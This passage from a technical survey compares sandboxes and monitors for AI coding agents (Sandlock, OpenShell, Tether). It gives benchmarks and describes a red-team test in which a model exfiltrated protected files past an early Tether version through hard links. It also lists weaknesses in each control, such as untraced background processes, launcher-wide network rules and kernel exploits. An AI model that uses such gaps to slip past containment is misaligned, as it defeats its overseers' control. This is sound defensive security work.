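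Sandlock can also apply different rules to each command in a pipeline, where each command passes its output to the next. In one of Wang and Zheng's examples, `cat` can read a directory of private data, but the next command can process only what `cat` sends it. An agent could use this to keep private files, network access and text from strangers in separate processes, although someone still has to divide the work sensibly.

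Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on a small Linux workstation. I calculated the Docker figures for starting `echo` and for Redis from the ratios they report, so those figures are approximate.

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running `echo`, start to finish | 1 ms | 6 ms | 260 ms |
| Redis, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | 57,000 |
| Redis, time within which 99% of requests finish | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | 1.5 ms |
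| Sending a small message and getting a reply | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The short start-up time matters because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. The Redis test mostly used fixed rules, so it shows that those rules add almost no overhead. The last row shows that the supervisor adds about 35 microseconds to each exchange when it has to handle the messages. That delay is negligible next to a request to a language model, but none of these tests measures a large build in which the supervisor handles every file the compiler opens. Sandlock does this when it captures a command's changes so that the user can keep or discard them.

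Python, `make`, Node.js and the test runner pytest all ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories. Wang and Zheng have not yet tested a wider range of tools.

Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel bugs, side channels (leaks through effects such as timing) and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. Its developers recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile programs on a shared machine. Sandlock restricts what a shell can do, especially over the network, but the kernel interface remains large because the filter still lets most system calls through to the host.

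### OpenShell

NVIDIA introduced OpenShell, its open-source sandbox for agents, at a conference in March 2026 (Waters, 2026, *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents*). OpenShell also uses Landlock for files and seccomp notifications for the network, but its supervisor runs outside the sandbox, for example in a separate container.

When npm opens a connection, software in the sandbox intercepts the call, identifies the program that made it and passes the request to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the program, host and port against the policy. If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor opens it itself and relays the data. It can also add a password or access key to the data it relays, so the agent never holds the real one.

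NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes a second barrier that should make the race much less serious. The sandbox has no other route to the network, because its Docker container has networking turned off or its virtual machine has no network device. A program that changed an address after the check would therefore have nowhere to connect.

OpenShell's network rules also resemble per-command profiles, because every rule names the programs it applies to. A policy can let git reach GitHub without giving Python the same access. OpenShell records a fingerprint of each program when it first runs and refuses its connections if the file later changes, so an agent cannot simply replace git with another program.

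But a rule can also match a program further up the process tree, so permission for a launcher can extend to everything it starts. npm runs on Node.js, so a rule that names Node.js to let npm reach the registry would also cover any JavaScript program the agent writes.

OpenShell lets the user change network rules while the agent works, but the user has to recreate the sandbox to change file or system-call rules. If the agent proposes a new network rule, OpenShell uses formal verification to look for risky new access, such as a new host that would receive credentials, and leaves those cases to a person. By default, OpenShell only logs violations of rules about individual web requests and still forwards the traffic.

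NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists 21 system calls that the sandbox always refuses to an agent's programs, including `ptrace` and `io_uring_setup`. The sandbox also blocks a few other calls, such as those for loading kernel modules, and the encryption sockets behind Copy Fail. This is still a denylist, which leaves well over 300 calls available.

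OpenShell would also break two steps of the earlier session. The debugger would fail because it needs `ptrace`, and Chromium could not build its own sandbox because OpenShell blocks new user namespaces and additional seccomp filters. OpenShell thus restricts what the agent is allowed to do much more than it reduces the kernel interface the agent can reach, unless the user runs it with a virtual machine.

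### Judging a command by its effects

None of these rules connects a private file with a copy made two commands earlier. Google DeepMind's Tether, which Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tether*, keeps track of such copies by recording what each command does. It handles a command as follows:

1. Tether gives the command a staged view of the disk. The command can read the real files, but its changes go to a temporary layer.
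2. It records the command's system calls with `strace`, a standard Linux tracing tool, and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy.
3. It translates the record into a few kinds of action, such as reading a file, copying one or uploading one.
4. It checks these actions against a policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

Each network request needs a decision while the command is still running, because the command may be waiting for a reply. Tether checks everything the command has done so far, then forwards or drops the request.

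Tether also labels each file with one of four secrecy levels: public, internal, sensitive or secret. A copy gets its source's label, and a file made from several others gets the highest of their labels. The agent has a level too, which rises when it reads something more secret.

In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive company inventory over it, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report now has the inventory's label. It would also block the second upload if the agent had copied the inventory through several temporary files. A rule that permits this file and this server would allow both uploads.

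System calls do not show exactly how data moves inside a program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved seven properties of it. One is that secret data can reach only the local machine, whatever sequence of permitted actions the agent takes. The proofs assume that Tether has translated the system calls correctly. To test this, the researchers had a model try to steal or change protected files in ten tasks. The model succeeded 40 percent of the time against an early version, which missed hard links (second names for the same file). It never succeeded against the third version.

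They also replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks and compared Tether with Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a model judges each action:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless sessions blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Automatic mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Automatic mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

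The perfect score covers only sessions in which Tether could model every action. The researchers also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark sessions, so it might do worse on unfamiliar work. And someone had to specify which files and servers each task needed, though they did this without looking at the attacks.

Of the 74 harmless sessions that Tether blocked, 50 involved changes to protected system files, for example when installing a package changed `/etc/passwd`. Seven contacted a server that the task had not mentioned. The other 17 read files marked as secret or sensitive, often by accident. A command such as `grep -r`, which searches every file under a directory, may open a private key even if nothing from the key appears in its output. Tether cannot determine from the system calls whether the agent saw the key's contents, so it treats the agent as having read the key and restricts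 what it does next.

Other ordinary commands fit badly too:

- Tether stops tracing when the main command ends, so it cannot follow a background process such as the test server in the earlier session. A policy can block these processes.
- A database query may move private data between tables without leaving a useful trace in the system calls. Tether can block access to the database, but it cannot yet follow the data.
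- Programs can use `io_uring` or shared memory to move data without the usual calls, so Tether blocks both.
- Tether could read encrypted web traffic only for the simulated servers in the tests.

Sistla and colleagues report that `strace` slowed their experiments considerably, so they suggest replacing it with a faster tracer. They do not give a figure for the overhead.

Tether can make an agent's authority much more precise, because it can allow or reject the same command depending on where its data came from. It does not make the kernel interface smaller. The command makes its system calls to the host's kernel before Tether checks them, so a kernel exploit could take control during the trial run, and discarding the changed files would not undo it.

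Tether also cannot recognize harmful code in a file that the agent is supposed to edit, since the trace shows only an ordinary write. Sistla and colleagues estimate that about 28 percent of the sessions in one benchmark and 22 percent in the other require a person or another model to judge the content itself.
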